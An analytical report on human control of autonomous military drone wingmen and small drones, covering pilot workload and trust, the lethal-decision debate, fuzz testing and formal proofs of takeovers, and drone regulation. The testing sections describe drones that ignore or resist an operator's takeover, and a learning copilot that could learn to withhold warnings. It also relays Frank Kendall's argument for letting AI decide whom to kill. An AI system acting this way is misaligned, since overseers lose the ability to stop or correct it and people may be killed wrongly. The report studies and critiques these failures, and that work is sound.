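Two kinds of software control each drone. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter programmes, described them at a panel in February 2026 (Air & Space Forces Association, *AI Autonomy in the Fight*, 2026). "Flight autonomy" handles basics such as taking off, following waypoints and not crashing. "Mission autonomy" does what a pilot in the seat would otherwise do, such as interpreting sensor data and choosing how to carry out a task. Helfrich compared the fighter pilot, who doesn't steer the drone, to a coach who is "calling the plays".

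| Task | Who or what does it |
|---|---|
| Taking off, following a route, staying in the air | Flight autonomy |
| Interpreting sensor data, working out how to carry out an order | Mission autonomy |
| Choosing the task | The fighter pilot |
| Deciding to use lethal force | A human |

Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the experimental unit, outlined the exchange between pilot and drone at another panel, in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026). It works roughly like this:

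1. The pilot selects a task on a tablet in the cockpit.
2. A datalink carries the order to the drone's mission autonomy.
3. The mission autonomy works out the manoeuvres, within limits that the flight autonomy enforces.
4. The drone sends back information, so the pilot can check that it is doing what she meant.

Separating flight autonomy from mission autonomy has a safety benefit. Flight autonomy is tied to the aircraft's airworthiness, so it changes slowly. Developers can change mission autonomy much faster because the flight software still limits what it can do. In February 2026, a drone switched from one company's mission autonomy to another's in flight. But these limits only keep the aircraft safe in the air, and can't stop the mission software from directing it to the wrong target.

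That makes the last row of the table the most important. Helfrich called human control of the lethal decision "a red line". This rules out a drone that chooses to kill by itself, but it leaves open how the human decides. A pilot might identify the target herself and order the drone to attack it, or the software might propose a target and she might press a button to approve it. Both satisfy the rule, but in the second case the quality of her decision depends on the information the software has selected for her.

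It may also be unclear which pilot is in charge of a drone. Jensen expects dozens of people to deal with the same drone in a day, as one pilot hands it to another. The Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps also want to be able to exchange control of their drones. At each handover, two pilots might each believe that the other is in charge, or the new pilot might inherit an order she doesn't know about. The Nogales crash began with a handover between two consoles in the same room, while these handovers will take place between moving aircraft.

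People who never command a drone also have to rely on it. Jensen gave the example of 150 aircraft flying together, with the drones in their own block of airspace. Every crew in the formation has to trust that the drones will stay there.

### One pilot and one drone

The Air Force has ordered two drone designs into production, the FQ-42 Vengeance from General Atomics and the FQ-44 Fury from Anduril (the prototypes are the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A). *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the Air Force wants them to enter service around the end of the decade and wants to own at least 500 by 2032. F-22 Raptor pilots are due to be the first to command them from the air.

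F-22 pilots first practised with an older General Atomics drone, the MQ-20 Avenger, in place of the new drones. In October 2025 one pilot used a tablet to direct an MQ-20 over a Nevada test range, as Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) reported. Ground operators at first controlled the new drones. Military Times (2026) described a February flight in which a YFQ-42A carried out a ground operator's commands for more than four hours. When both new designs flew beside crewed fighters that summer, the fighters' crews did not control them.

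In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed a drone wingman in flight, as D'Urso (2026) reports in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*. According to the Air Force, the pilot gave "high-level tactical directives to a single YFQ-44A". The drone's software turned these into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

The test showed that the whole chain, from the pilot's tablet to the drone's response, works in flight on real aircraft. Flight testing matters because a tablet that works on a bench may be awkward to use in a cramped, vibrating cockpit. But the test used one pilot and one drone, so it couldn't show how workload grows with more drones or what happens when two require the pilot's attention at once. The combat tasks were simulated, so the pilot never had to decide whether to release a real weapon at a real target. A pilot on a planned demonstration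 also knows which drone to watch and roughly what it is about to do.

A month later, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that several of the drones had flown together for the first time, using Shield AI's mission autonomy. This is progress on the software side. If drones keep themselves in formation, the pilot has less to manage, but she still has to understand what the formation is doing.

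### Too much data for one pilot

At a conference on simulation and training on 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, warned that this understanding could be the hard part. He said operators in general already face a "massive cognitive load". Without careful design, he said, "we risk drowning people in the data" once the drones and their sensors are all connected.

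How bad this gets depends on how many drones each pilot commands. Trevithick found no clear current figure, but past proposals range from three to eight drones per crewed fighter. Helfrich has spoken of calling plays for four. The fleet goal creates pressure for higher numbers, because flying all 500 drones at once would take about 167 fighter pilots at three drones each, but only 63 at eight. The fan-out estimate used for swarms is little help in choosing a ratio, because it assumes that the operator has nothing else to do.

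A pilot flying at 1,000 kilometres per hour covers about 1.4 kilometres in the five seconds it takes to read a message on the tablet, and during that time she isn't looking outside or at her own instruments. Jensen said in February that the burden of managing other aircraft in a formation was "quite high", though he expected it to fall as the software improved.

Cropsey's solution is to hide the complexity. He compared the ideal interface to a smartphone, which is very complicated inside but simple to use. Jensen made the same comparison when asked whether pilots needed a manual for the tablet. This seems right for most orders; for example, a pilot who wants a drone to move to another area shouldn't have to think about its route.

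The comparison works less well for weapons. A wrong tap on a phone rarely matters, and the user can usually undo it. Cropsey also wants decisions about "where to point, what to shoot" to be largely intuitive for the person in the battle. To do this, software has to combine the data from many sensors and discard most of it. If it wrongly merges a civilian aircraft's track with a hostile one, the pilot may see a single clear symbol and make the wrong decision without hesitation. A safer display would stay simple while the sensors agree and show the disagreement when they don't, even though this adds to the pilot's workload at a bad moment.

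### How DARPA measured pilots' trust

Whether a pilot looks at the details also depends on how much she trusts the software. DARPA studied this in an earlier programme, Air Combat Evolution, which it began in 2019. The programme used dogfights, close combat between aircraft, to test whether pilots would let software fly while they managed the wider battle.

Testing began in simulation, where a program from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in dogfights in August 2020. The result showed skill but gave little indication of whether pilots could trust the program to fly near them. It had perfect information about its opponent's position, which no real aircraft has, and it flew in ways that safety rules forbid in training.

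In the trust experiments, which DARPA described in 2021, University of Iowa researchers put two pilots in an L-29, a small training jet. Software generated steering commands and the safety pilot in front carried them out by hand, so the aircraft appeared to the pilot in the back to be flying itself. The pilot in the back did a separate battle-management task on a screen while sensors recorded her physical responses. The researchers could then compare how much time she spent on the task with how much she spent checking on the aircraft.

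Counting how often pilots look outside is better than asking whether they trust the software, because people don't always act on their questionnaire answers. But the count measures reliance, which is good only when the software is reliable enough to justify it. Suppose a pilot looks outside twelve times a minute on her first flight and four times a minute on her tenth. She may have learned how reliable the software is, or she may have grown complacent. To tell the difference, researchers could make the software less reliable in some conditions and see whether she checks more often, as a pilot with calibrated trust would.

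The programme then moved to the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that software can fly. DARPA reported that it made 21 test flights with AI in control between December 2022 and September 2023, and that engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software in that time. In September 2023 it flew dogfights against a crewed F-16, coming within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) of it. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off, but DARPA reported that they didn't need to during the dogfights.

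These flights were impressive and answered the main worry from 2020, because the software now had to obey the safety rules. They are less conclusive about reliability. Even 21 flights in a row without an intervention would be compatible with a true rate of about one intervention in eight flights. The software also kept changing, so the early and later flights tested different versions. The published counts of flights and lines of code describe the engineering, not how much the pilots trusted the software.

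These experiments also differ from commanding the new drones because the person in the L-29 or X-62A sat in the aircraft, felt it turn and could take over within a moment. A pilot commanding a drone can't feel it move and has no control stick for it, so she has to judge it from symbols on a tablet and whatever she can see outside. Someone who trusts software to fly her own aircraft may therefore be much more cautious about a drone behind her, or less cautious because her life doesn't depend on it.

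### Trust in the 2026 trials

Helfrich told both February panels that pilots in the newer trials asked for every piece of information and wanted to control every detail when they first tried the tablet. After watching the drones perform hundreds of times in simulation, they asked for less and preferred to give short orders. Experienced users then told newcomers that they wouldn't need all that data.

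Helfrich regards this as trust developing as planned, and it may be, but complacency would look the same. The advice to newcomers deserves the most attention, because an experienced pilot who has seen a drone succeed hundreds of times has a reason to look away, while a newcomer has only that pilot's word. It would be safer to let each pilot reduce the display after she has built up her own experience with the software, including its failures.

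The simulator can provide such experience cheaply if it is realistic. Helfrich said that both companies' mission software had behaved in flight as it had in simulation, although engineers were still learning how to account for wind. That is encouraging for ordinary conditions, but it doesn't show that the simulator also reproduces jamming, damaged sensors or a deceptive enemy.

In July 2026, Frank Kendall, Secretary of the Air Force until 2025, made a much stronger claim for the teams. He said that in simulations, pilots with drones were "not losing any manned fighters" and were heavily beating pilots without them (Defense News, 2026). He didn't say how many simulated battles he was referring to. The side with drones presumably had more aircraft and weapons, which would help even if the teaming were poor. To isolate the effect of teaming, the Air Force could give both sides the same drones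 and vary the interface or the number of drones per pilot.

Exercises with real aircraft have also begun. In April 2026, members of the experimental unit, not test pilots or engineers, controlled every flight of a YFQ-44A during an exercise in California, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. Another exercise followed at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft at Creech* emphasises reliability, range and flights alongside crewed aircraft, and adds that independent operational testers observed. Neither account includes a workload score or a measurement of trust, but both show that operators were involved before the design was final, which is one of the things Penney asked for. Trevithick (2026), in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*,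 reported that the drones were also due to join crewed aircraft in a large exercise called Emerald Flag in September.

The programme's fast software updates could undermine the trust that these exercises build. Jensen wants pilots to be able to land, complain about something the drone did, and find a corrected version the next morning. That speed is a real advantage in a war, but after an update, a pilot who has watched the drone do something correctly two hundred times has only seen the old version do it. Klein and colleagues' warning that a more adaptable partner is harder to predict applies especially strongly here. When Penney asked at the February panel how the Air Force would train people to keep up with changing software, Brigadier General David Epperson replied, "We're not there yet". A sensible minimum would be to tell pilots which behaviours have changed and let them try the new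 version in a simulator before they fly with it.

Pilots also need to find out why a drone did something unexpected. After a flight, fighter pilots go through their mistakes together and keep asking why until they reach the cause. A drone can't take part in that conversation, and Jensen found that having an engineer search through the code didn't work either. He would like to ask a large language model instead. Helfrich's team has built a simulation laboratory that records which commands the mission software gave and which inputs led to them. These records are a safer basis for an explanation, because a language model can give a convincing reason that had nothing to do with what the drone did. Its explanation is only useful if somebody can check it against the record.

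Shannon Pallone, who manages command systems for the US Space Force and also spoke in February, recalled that her team had to remove the automation from one system because users couldn't understand its answers. The team could put the automation back once users knew which factors went into a recommendation and could explain it to their superiors.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The rule that a human makes the lethal decision is stricter than the Pentagon's general policy on autonomy in weapons. That policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human to approve every shot.

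The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human action, even if a person is watching and could stop it. A drone that attacks only targets the pilot has selected would therefore be semi-autonomous, but the same drone would count as autonomous if it could select targets itself while the pilot held only a veto. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, with exceptions that include some defensive systems.

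The directive also requires that the interface be understandable to trained operators, give them clear feedback on the system's status, and include clear procedures for turning functions on and off. If a semi-autonomous weapon on a drone loses communications, it must not select new targets by itself.

This last requirement still allows the drone to attack a target that the pilot selected before the link failed. Her decision may be out of date by then, because an aircraft she identified as hostile might have turned away or a friendly one might have moved close to it. The longer the drone can act on an old order, the less her judgment controls the result. A time limit on each authorisation would help, although an enemy could then protect a target by jamming the link until the time ran out.

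The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, and that version was still the basis for debate in the summer of 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that "appropriate levels" has never had a clear definition. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would put the directive's review process into law and specify what human judgment requires in practice. Under the draft, weapons would need:

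- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or stop
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- enough monitoring data for the people in control
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target

*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly contributed a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The draft bill would also create a register of failures and near misses and forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but it encourages the military to use autonomous systems as much as possible.

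These requirements are far more useful to an engineer than the word "appropriate". The records, for example, would let investigators see what the software had shown a pilot before she approved an attack. Manual control is harder to apply to these drones because they have no remote pilot. It would have to mean something like an order to stop attacking and fly home. That order needs a working link, so the drone must also behave safely if the link is lost.

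The draft leaves testing to an office whose proposed budget the Pentagon had cut by two thirds. The definitions are also disputed. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for an update and observes that nobody can agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

### Should software ever make the lethal decision?

Kendall thinks human approval shouldn't always be required. Military Times (July 2026) reported his view that once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, people should "let the AI do it". He added the condition that "you got to be confident of that".

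He mainly argued that humans make these decisions badly because they get tired and frightened, which sometimes leads armed people to kill, while software gets neither tired nor frightened. He gave the example of a soldier on a firing range deciding whether to shoot at pop-up targets, and expected AI to become perfect at this. He also suggested that many Americans would rather have a robot than a police officer stop their car, since its makers can program it not to shoot.

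While secretary, Kendall rode in an AI-controlled F-16 during a practice fight against an experienced pilot. Both aircraft had to stay above 10,000 feet, and whenever the AI reached that floor, it climbed and went straight back into the manoeuvre. Kendall concluded from the flight that the AI was already at least as good as the best pilots at this task and would beat a tired or inexperienced one.

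The ride is good evidence about flying but provides none about choosing whom to kill, because everyone in the exercise already knew who the opponent was. The firing range has the same limitation, since someone has decided in advance which targets are hostile. In war, the difficult cases are often those in which nobody has yet determined whether the target is hostile. For example, an aircraft that fails to answer the radio may be an attacker or an airliner with a broken transmitter.

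Kendall's condition is also harder to meet than it sounds. To be 95 per cent confident that software attacks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 decisions, testers need about 3,000 decisions without an error. A simulator can produce those in a night, but the calculation holds only if the simulated decisions resemble real ones, and an enemy has good reason to create situations the testers left out. A software flaw may also be in hundreds of drones at once, whereas other pilots usually don't repeat one exhausted pilot's mistake.

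Responsibility is the other main reason to keep the decision with people. "You don't enforce laws against machines, you enforce them against people," Kendall told a defence forum while in office, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*. He saw the task as finding ways to hold people to account, and did not conclude that the military should limit its use of AI. That could work if a commander answers for the decision to deploy a drone with known limits. It works less well when the drone does something that neither she nor its makers foresaw. Meaningful human control is supposed to close that gap.

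However, a human decision protects people only if there is time to make it. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI may select targets faster than humans can verify them. If a pilot has two seconds to approve a target and cannot check it, she is responsible for the decision without having exercised any judgment. Defenders of human control therefore have to accept slower attacks or fewer drones per pilot. Kendall's side can fairly reply that a tired person who approves targets all day is not a safeguard either.

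Both sides should welcome Kendall's suggestion that the Air Force use intensive simulation to monitor operators and find out whether their interventions were necessary. The airport-defence study lacked this information, and without it nobody can say whether a person makes the drones' decisions better or worse. The results might differ by type of decision. For example, a pilot might be poor at correcting a drone's flying but good at noticing that a target makes no sense.

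His example of a robot police officer also suggests a less risky use of the machine's advantages than the one he proposes. The robot is attractive because it can hold fire when a frightened officer would shoot. A drone's software could likewise block or delay an attack, for example when its sensors disagree about the target, while only a person could order one. This would prevent some wrongful killings, and the software's mistakes would mostly be failures to shoot. Those failures can also be dangerous, because a pilot under attack may be relying on the drone to defend her.

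## Testing drones together with their human operators

An order to hold fire or fly home protects people only if the drone carries it out immediately, and tests of a drone flying by itself can't show whether it will. In spring 2023, a drone belonging to researchers at the University of Notre Dame left its route and climbed to 734 feet (224 metres) above the ground, far over the legal limit of 400 feet. *HIFuzz*, the group's paper on unexpected human inputs, attributes the incident to a combination of small mistakes. The planned route crossed a geofence, and the pilot hadn't set what the drone should do there. At the boundary, the drone switched to a mode in which a person controls its height. The throttle stick was slightly above neutral, so the drone climbed. The pilot lost track of where it was going and acted too late.

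The drone ran PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot. In its "offboard" mode, an onboard computer steers and the throttle stick has no effect. In "stabilised" mode, the autopilot only keeps the aircraft level, and the stick controls motor power. As with the Nogales lever, the throttle stick's wrong position did no harm until control passed from the computer to the pilot.

Every part of this system could have passed its own test. The geofence would have worked with the right setting, and stabilised mode would have worked with an alert pilot and the stick at neutral. The accident required a particular combination of mode, stick position and timing, which a tester who varies one of these at a time is unlikely to find.

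### Generating human mistakes

Fuzz testing is a standard way to look for such combinations. A program generates many varied inputs, often unlikely ones, and feeds them to software to see which ones make it fail. *HIFuzz* applies this to human actions. Each test specifies a mission, the wind, who acts, which control they use, and the flight mode and stage of flight when they act. In one example, the pilot pushes the throttle to the top during take-off in a 20-knot wind and later switches to stabilised mode. A mission commander then presses the button that sends the drone home.

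The researchers started from two incidents, the 2023 climb and a takeover that ended in a hard landing. Around these they defined about 160,000 combinations of modes, flight stages, stick positions, geofence settings, winds and human actions. Their tests move through three levels:

1. Software plays the human in a simulator. It waits until the drone reaches the chosen mode and stage, then sends the signals that a radio controller would send. The researchers ran 700 of these tests and flagged flights that went too high, lasted too long, landed too fast or didn't finish. They grouped the results into nine clusters and picked 29 tests, favouring abnormal ones.
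2. A person repeats the chosen tests in the simulator with a real radio controller, following prompts on a phone.
3. After a safety review and any necessary fixes, a pilot repeats the test with a real drone.

At the second level, the researchers judged 19 of the 29 tests problematic. They had deliberately picked suspicious cases, so this figure doesn't show how often tests fail in general. The tests were also hard to judge, and four reviewers at first agreed on only 17 of the 29. In three tests, the pilot pressed the switch that should stop the motors. One drone landed at once, one flew home, and one resisted the pilot's control and crashed.

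That last drone's software had not detected that a person was intervening. The researchers called the fault entirely unanticipated, although Cleland-Huang and colleagues had described the same kind of conflict over control the year before. Developers can evidently know about a type of hazard without knowing where it is in their own code. Another surprise was a switch on the radio controller that let the operator select offboard mode by hand, after which the drone stopped responding to the controller. Other tests exposed missing failsafe settings and mode changes that the drone made without alerting anyone.

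The tests also showed why pilots misplaced the throttle stick. PX4 armed the motors only if the stick was fully down, but a safe takeover needed it at neutral, so the pilot had to move it during take-off while watching several drones leave the ground. Pilots almost always remembered to move it but often stopped slightly off neutral. Reminders would have helped little, so the researchers changed the software to allow take-off with the stick at neutral. They could not have found this fix with simulated pilots alone, because software can easily place a stick exactly and doesn't get stressed.

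The people in these tests still had little freedom. They were two members of the research team, and they followed instructions on the phone about what to do and when. The results show what a drone does after a given mistake, but not how often operators make that mistake or whether they would recover from it. Very little had reached the third level. The paper mentions one completed field test in one passage and two in another.

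Some faults first appear in the field. For several months, the group's drones had a take-off fault that occurred about once in seven real take-offs but never in the simulator. Even a fault that common is easy to miss. The chance of ten take-offs in a row without it is (6/7)¹⁰, or about 21 per cent, and the chance falls below 5 per cent only at 20 take-offs.

### When the drone ignores a takeover

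In January 2026 the same group published a more automated method, SaFUZZ. Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, used it on Drone Response, whose Onboard Pilot selects tasks while PX4 runs its own modes underneath. Either can change what the drone is doing, and so can a person with a radio controller. SaFUZZ looks for moments when the three don't fit together:

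1. Experts choose which tasks, modes, human commands, delays and disturbances to combine, guided by a hazard analysis.
2. The program flies a simulated mission that should lead to the chosen combination. When the drone first reaches it, a timer starts, and after a random delay the program sends the command.
3. A decision tree classifies the flight as passed, failed or invalid. If a person should have taken control halfway, a drone that completes its mission perfectly has failed.
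4. The program groups similar failures. From each group it takes the most typical and the least typical, and runs more tests around them with different timing.
5. It works out the smallest sets of conditions that are enough to cause each failure and draws them as a fault tree for the developers.

Chambers and colleagues ran 11,160 tests on one system, a January 2024 version of Drone Response. The tests took 248 hours of computing. Only 77 flights failed, and these failures represented 11 distinct cases. Seven were faults in how Drone Response changed tasks and modes. In five of these, the drone ignored or delayed a command from the radio controller, and in the other two it switched back and forth between modes. Of the remaining four cases, one was a fault in PX4 and three were false alarms, which occurred because the decision tree didn't account for PX4 treating two hovering modes as the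 same.

One of the ignored commands was an operator's attempt to take control during take-off. PX4 begins a take-off in stabilised mode and switches to offboard mode a few seconds later. If the drone lurches towards a bystander as it leaves the ground, the operator might flip the switch to "position" mode, in which the drone should stop and hold its place until she moves the sticks. But if PX4 is still in stabilised mode, the system doesn't register the command, and the software continues the take-off while the operator believes she is flying the drone.

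The result depends on when she acts. For each row, Chambers and colleagues ran 20 simulated take-offs.

| Delay before the operator flips the switch | Takeovers that failed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 to 1 second | 100% |
| 1 to 5 seconds | 65% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 0% |

Once PX4 was in offboard mode, the same switch worked every time, so a team that rehearses takeovers only with the drone already flying its mission would never see the problem. But an operator who takes over in the first second probably does so because something is badly wrong. She could try again a few seconds later, but first she would have to realise that the switch had done nothing, even though it was already in the right position.

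These percentages are hard to reconcile with the first round of tests, in which 3,600 tests of human control produced only ten failures of any kind. If those tests were spread evenly, about 180 combined take-off with this switch, mostly at delays where every second-round test failed. Many of the 3,600 tests may have been invalid, but Chambers and colleagues don't say how many were.

A six-rotor drone also ignored the takeover in a field test, so the fault is real. Chambers and colleagues tried six of the seven Drone Response faults in flight, and four appeared. In one, the drone switched so violently between landing and continuing its flight that the pilot had to save it from crashing. The two faults that did not appear both involved geofences, which suggests that the simulator models geofences poorly. This is a problem because a geofence is often the last protection for people on the ground.

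The strongest argument for SaFUZZ is that it found faults ordinary testing had missed. Over 18 months, with thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights, the developers of Drone Response found only one of the faults that SaFUZZ identified. They had fixed one other fault of this type, in a feature that the tested version didn't have. The comparison covers only one system and relies partly on one software architect's judgement, but the gap is large.

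### Proving that a team meets its requirements

Fuzzing finds failures only in the cases it tries, whereas formal verification proves mathematically that a model meets its requirements in every case the model allows. Researchers were already including human behaviour in such proofs in the 2000s, and Matthew Bolton and colleagues reviewed the field in 2013. In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021), Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues applied the approach to a person and a machine that share decisions. They used a simulated air taxi with a pilot on board and software as the copilot, but a drone's operator could share decisions with software in the same way.

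The requirements came from crew resource management, the method airlines use to teach pilots to cooperate. One of its rules is that a crew member who passes on important information waits for an acknowledgement. Another is that the pilot in command listens to the others but makes the final decision.

Suppose tall buildings distort the satellite (GPS) position. The copilot software detects that the GPS position doesn't match the data from the lidar, which measures distances with a laser, and the inertial sensors, which track the aircraft's movement. The first rule requires the software to tell the pilot and wait for "agree" or "disagree". The second requires it to keep using GPS if the pilot disagrees. The pilot's display therefore has to include both answers. In the other scenario, the pilot sees a damaged vehicle on the landing pad and calls off the landing, and the software proposes other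 sites.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave each part of the team a contract, which lists what it may assume about its inputs and what it guarantees in return. For the sensor problem, the two main guarantees were:

- Pilot: answers "agree" or "disagree" whenever the software reports that a sensor is unreliable.
- Software: keeps the present sensor unless the pilot agrees that it is unreliable and a reliable one is available.

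They acknowledge that nobody can impose requirements on a human, so the pilot's contract describes expected behaviour. A program then checked whether the contracts together implied nine properties of the team. The most useful says that if the sensor in use is unreliable, then at least one of these is true:

(the pilot disagreed) or (the sensor was reliable one step earlier) or (no reliable sensor was available one step earlier).

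Suppose the last two are false. Then the sensor was already unreliable one step ago, and a reliable one was available. The software reported the problem, and by the contract the pilot answered. If she had agreed, the software would have switched to the other sensor. It didn't, so she must have disagreed.

All nine properties held, but some are less reassuring than they look. Under three of them, the aircraft can never have just one reliable sensor. This is true by definition, because the model counts a sensor as reliable if its position reading is close to at least one other sensor's. In a real city, two sensors could be wrong in the same way, causing the aircraft to reject the correct one. The aircraft would then be in the wrong place even though the proof was still valid.

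The contracts also don't show whether the actual software keeps to them. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore translated the software's rules into a second mathematical model and checked that too. The two checks and the simulations turned up nine errors, five of them in the copilot's design. For instance, the copilot missed the pilot's answer about the sensor, and it didn't check that the sensor it was switching to was reliable, although its contract required this. One mistake in the translation made false properties provable. A successful proof can therefore result from an error, so someone also has to check that false properties can't be proved in the model.

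### When the pilot doesn't answer

The main weakness is the pilot's contract, because the proof works only if she always answers, and a pilot dealing with a blocked landing pad might not. Bhattacharyya and colleagues left this case for later. Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues (2025) addressed it in *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* by treating a silent pilot as a fault, as an engineer might model a broken sensor.

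Two requirements then failed. The first was that the pilot answers. The second was the property about the unreliable sensor, for which the program produced a two-step counterexample. In the first step, the sensor in use is unreliable, a reliable one is available, and the pilot says nothing. In the second step, she is still silent and the aircraft is still using the unreliable sensor. None of the three permitted explanations applies, because she hasn't disagreed, the sensor didn't just fail, and an alternative was available. The copilot is following its contract exactly, but it and the pilot are both waiting, so the aircraft doesn't switch sensors.

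Ganeriwala and colleagues also let the software switch sensors automatically if the pilot doesn't respond within five seconds, subject to a safety threshold on the size of the error. This would break the deadlock, but it changes the pilot's role from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop. Silence now counts as consent, which waiting for an acknowledgement is meant to prevent. Five seconds is also a long time near buildings, since an aircraft flying at 40 metres per second covers 200 metres in that time. The researchers tested the automatic switch in a flight simulator but don't report a new proof for the revised team.

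Their copilot also learns when a pilot wants to hear about moderate sensor errors. It gets a reward when the pilot accepts a warning and a penalty when the pilot rejects one. It always reports severe errors, so it can't learn to withhold those. But the mathematical model covers only the exchange of warnings and answers, not how the learning changes later warnings. The pilot in the learning trials was a script with fixed preferences. A real pilot might reject warnings because she is busy, and the copilot would learn that she doesn't want them.

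### What counts as adequate evidence

Designers of conventional aircraft can often predict how a crew will respond to a failure from decades of experience with similar cockpits. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a May 2025 NASA paper by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, covers electric aircraft that take off vertically. It points out that designers have no such experience with new divisions of work between people and machines, and concludes that the predictions must come from dedicated studies and new data on how people respond.

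They also set conditions for counting a person as a protection against a failure. She needs enough time to respond and enough situation awareness to know what to do, and she must have kept her skills even though the machine normally does the job. The takeover during take-off could fail the first condition, because the danger may have passed by the time the software responds to her. It would probably fail the second as well, since she gets no indication that the switch didn't work.

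Neogi and colleagues warn that a safety analysis can't be trusted if its model leaves out a dangerous scenario. Research teams at Iowa State University and MIT have extended hazard analysis to look for such omissions and for unsafe combinations of human and machine commands. In slides for the same paper, Neogi and colleagues add that a single shared model can become a common cause of failure. If a drone's developers wrongly believe that takeovers always work during take-off, and build both their simulator and their proof on that belief, the simulator and the proof will agree on the same wrong result.

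People also do things that no contract contains. Neogi and colleagues cite a study of major airline incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55 per cent of the incidents, and in over 45 per cent of those cases, or roughly a quarter of all the incidents, the crew had no checklist or procedure for the problem. A test that counts only human mistakes doesn't measure this ability to improvise, and a design that passes it might still take away the information or practice that people need to do so.

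This standard is demanding, and there is no agreed method for meeting it. Neogi and colleagues found no well-established industry document on how to validate assumptions about human-machine interaction in a safety assessment. EUROCAE's *WG-63 SG-2*, a European working group, set June 2026 as its target for publishing guidance on human considerations in hazard assessments. *Challenges, Research, and Opportunities for Human–Machine Teaming in Aviation* (Graydon, Holbrook and colleagues, 2025) calls for research into how human-machine teams perform as a whole.

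No process finds every hazard, so Neogi and colleagues also want new human-machine teams to enter service in stages, with close monitoring for early signs of trouble. The teams would start with work such as firefighting and hurricane relief, where the people exposed to the unknown risks stand to gain the most. This is reasonable, but emergencies also put operators under the most stress, so the first operators would have the least attention to spare for unknown faults in the system.

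### Four methods applied to one takeover

The ignored takeover shows how differently the available methods would treat the same fault.

| Method | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with generated actions | The modes and delays at which the drone ignores the switch | Whether the real aircraft does the same, and how often people act at those moments |
| Trials with operators | How soon people reach for the switch, and whether they notice that it failed | Faults that the trial's scenarios don't trigger |
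| Field tests | That a real drone ignores the switch | Rare faults, and cases too dangerous to try |
| Formal proof | That no sequence of events in the model makes the drone ignore the switch | Whether the model matches the drone and the person |

A proof would have caught the fault only if the model had divided take-off into its stabilised and offboard phases. The team didn't know that this difference mattered until they used SaFUZZ, so they would have had little reason to include it, and in this case at least, simulation had to come first. Once the model included both phases, a proof could check that a repair works at every delay, whereas simulation can only test some of them.

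Trials with operators are still missing. GAMA's *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025), guidance from an association of aircraft manufacturers, describes including representative end users as a core best practice when assessing how people and machines interact. The fuzzing studies instead used members of the research team, and the air-taxi copilot learned from a script.

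A fairly simple trial would help. Researchers could have firefighters or other likely operators supervise simulated take-offs, make a few of them go wrong without warning, and record how long each person takes to flip the switch. Suppose that 40 per cent act within one second, 40 per cent within one to five seconds, and the rest later. With the failure rates from the simulator, the drone would ignore

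0.4 × 100% + 0.4 × 65% + 0.2 × 0% = 66%

of their takeovers. If everyone took at least five seconds, it would ignore none, but by then the drone might already have hit someone.

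## Aviation rules for people supervising automated drones

Aviation law has to settle what the person in charge of a drone must be able to do, so a drone that doesn't respond when that person tries to take over is a legal problem as well as a technical one. In the US, the FAA has so far written its rules on the assumption that a pilot flies one drone and can take over at any moment. It now proposes to drop that assumption for drones that fly out of sight. Europe is keeping the pilot's role, and its regulators are writing separate requirements for AI that shares the pilot's work.

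### One pilot, one drone

Most commercial flights of small drones in the United States come under Part 107, an FAA rule published in the Federal Register (2016). It forbids anyone to fly, command or act as visual observer for more than one drone at once. The pilot must also keep the drone in sight. The FAA can waive both limits, but it does not waive the sight requirement for companies paid to carry other people's goods. A waiver allowed one pilot in Orlando to launch 500 drones.

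As DRONELIFE (2025) explains, Part 107 makes individuals responsible even when they fly for a company, so a waiver for the whole company had to be in one person's name. This makes it clear who answers for a flight, but it also makes one employee answerable for equipment and procedures that her employer may have chosen. It also makes expansion slow. Pilot Institute, a training company, describes a pipeline operator that has to manage 20 separate waivers to keep its inspections running.

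### The FAA's plan for flights out of sight

In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a rule for routine drone flights beyond visual line of sight. It would cover flights at or below 400 feet for uses such as package delivery, farming, surveying and public safety. The FAA reasoned that "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease" as drones become more autonomous, because the industry already relies more on technology than on human intervention to keep flights safe (quoted in DroneXL, 2025).

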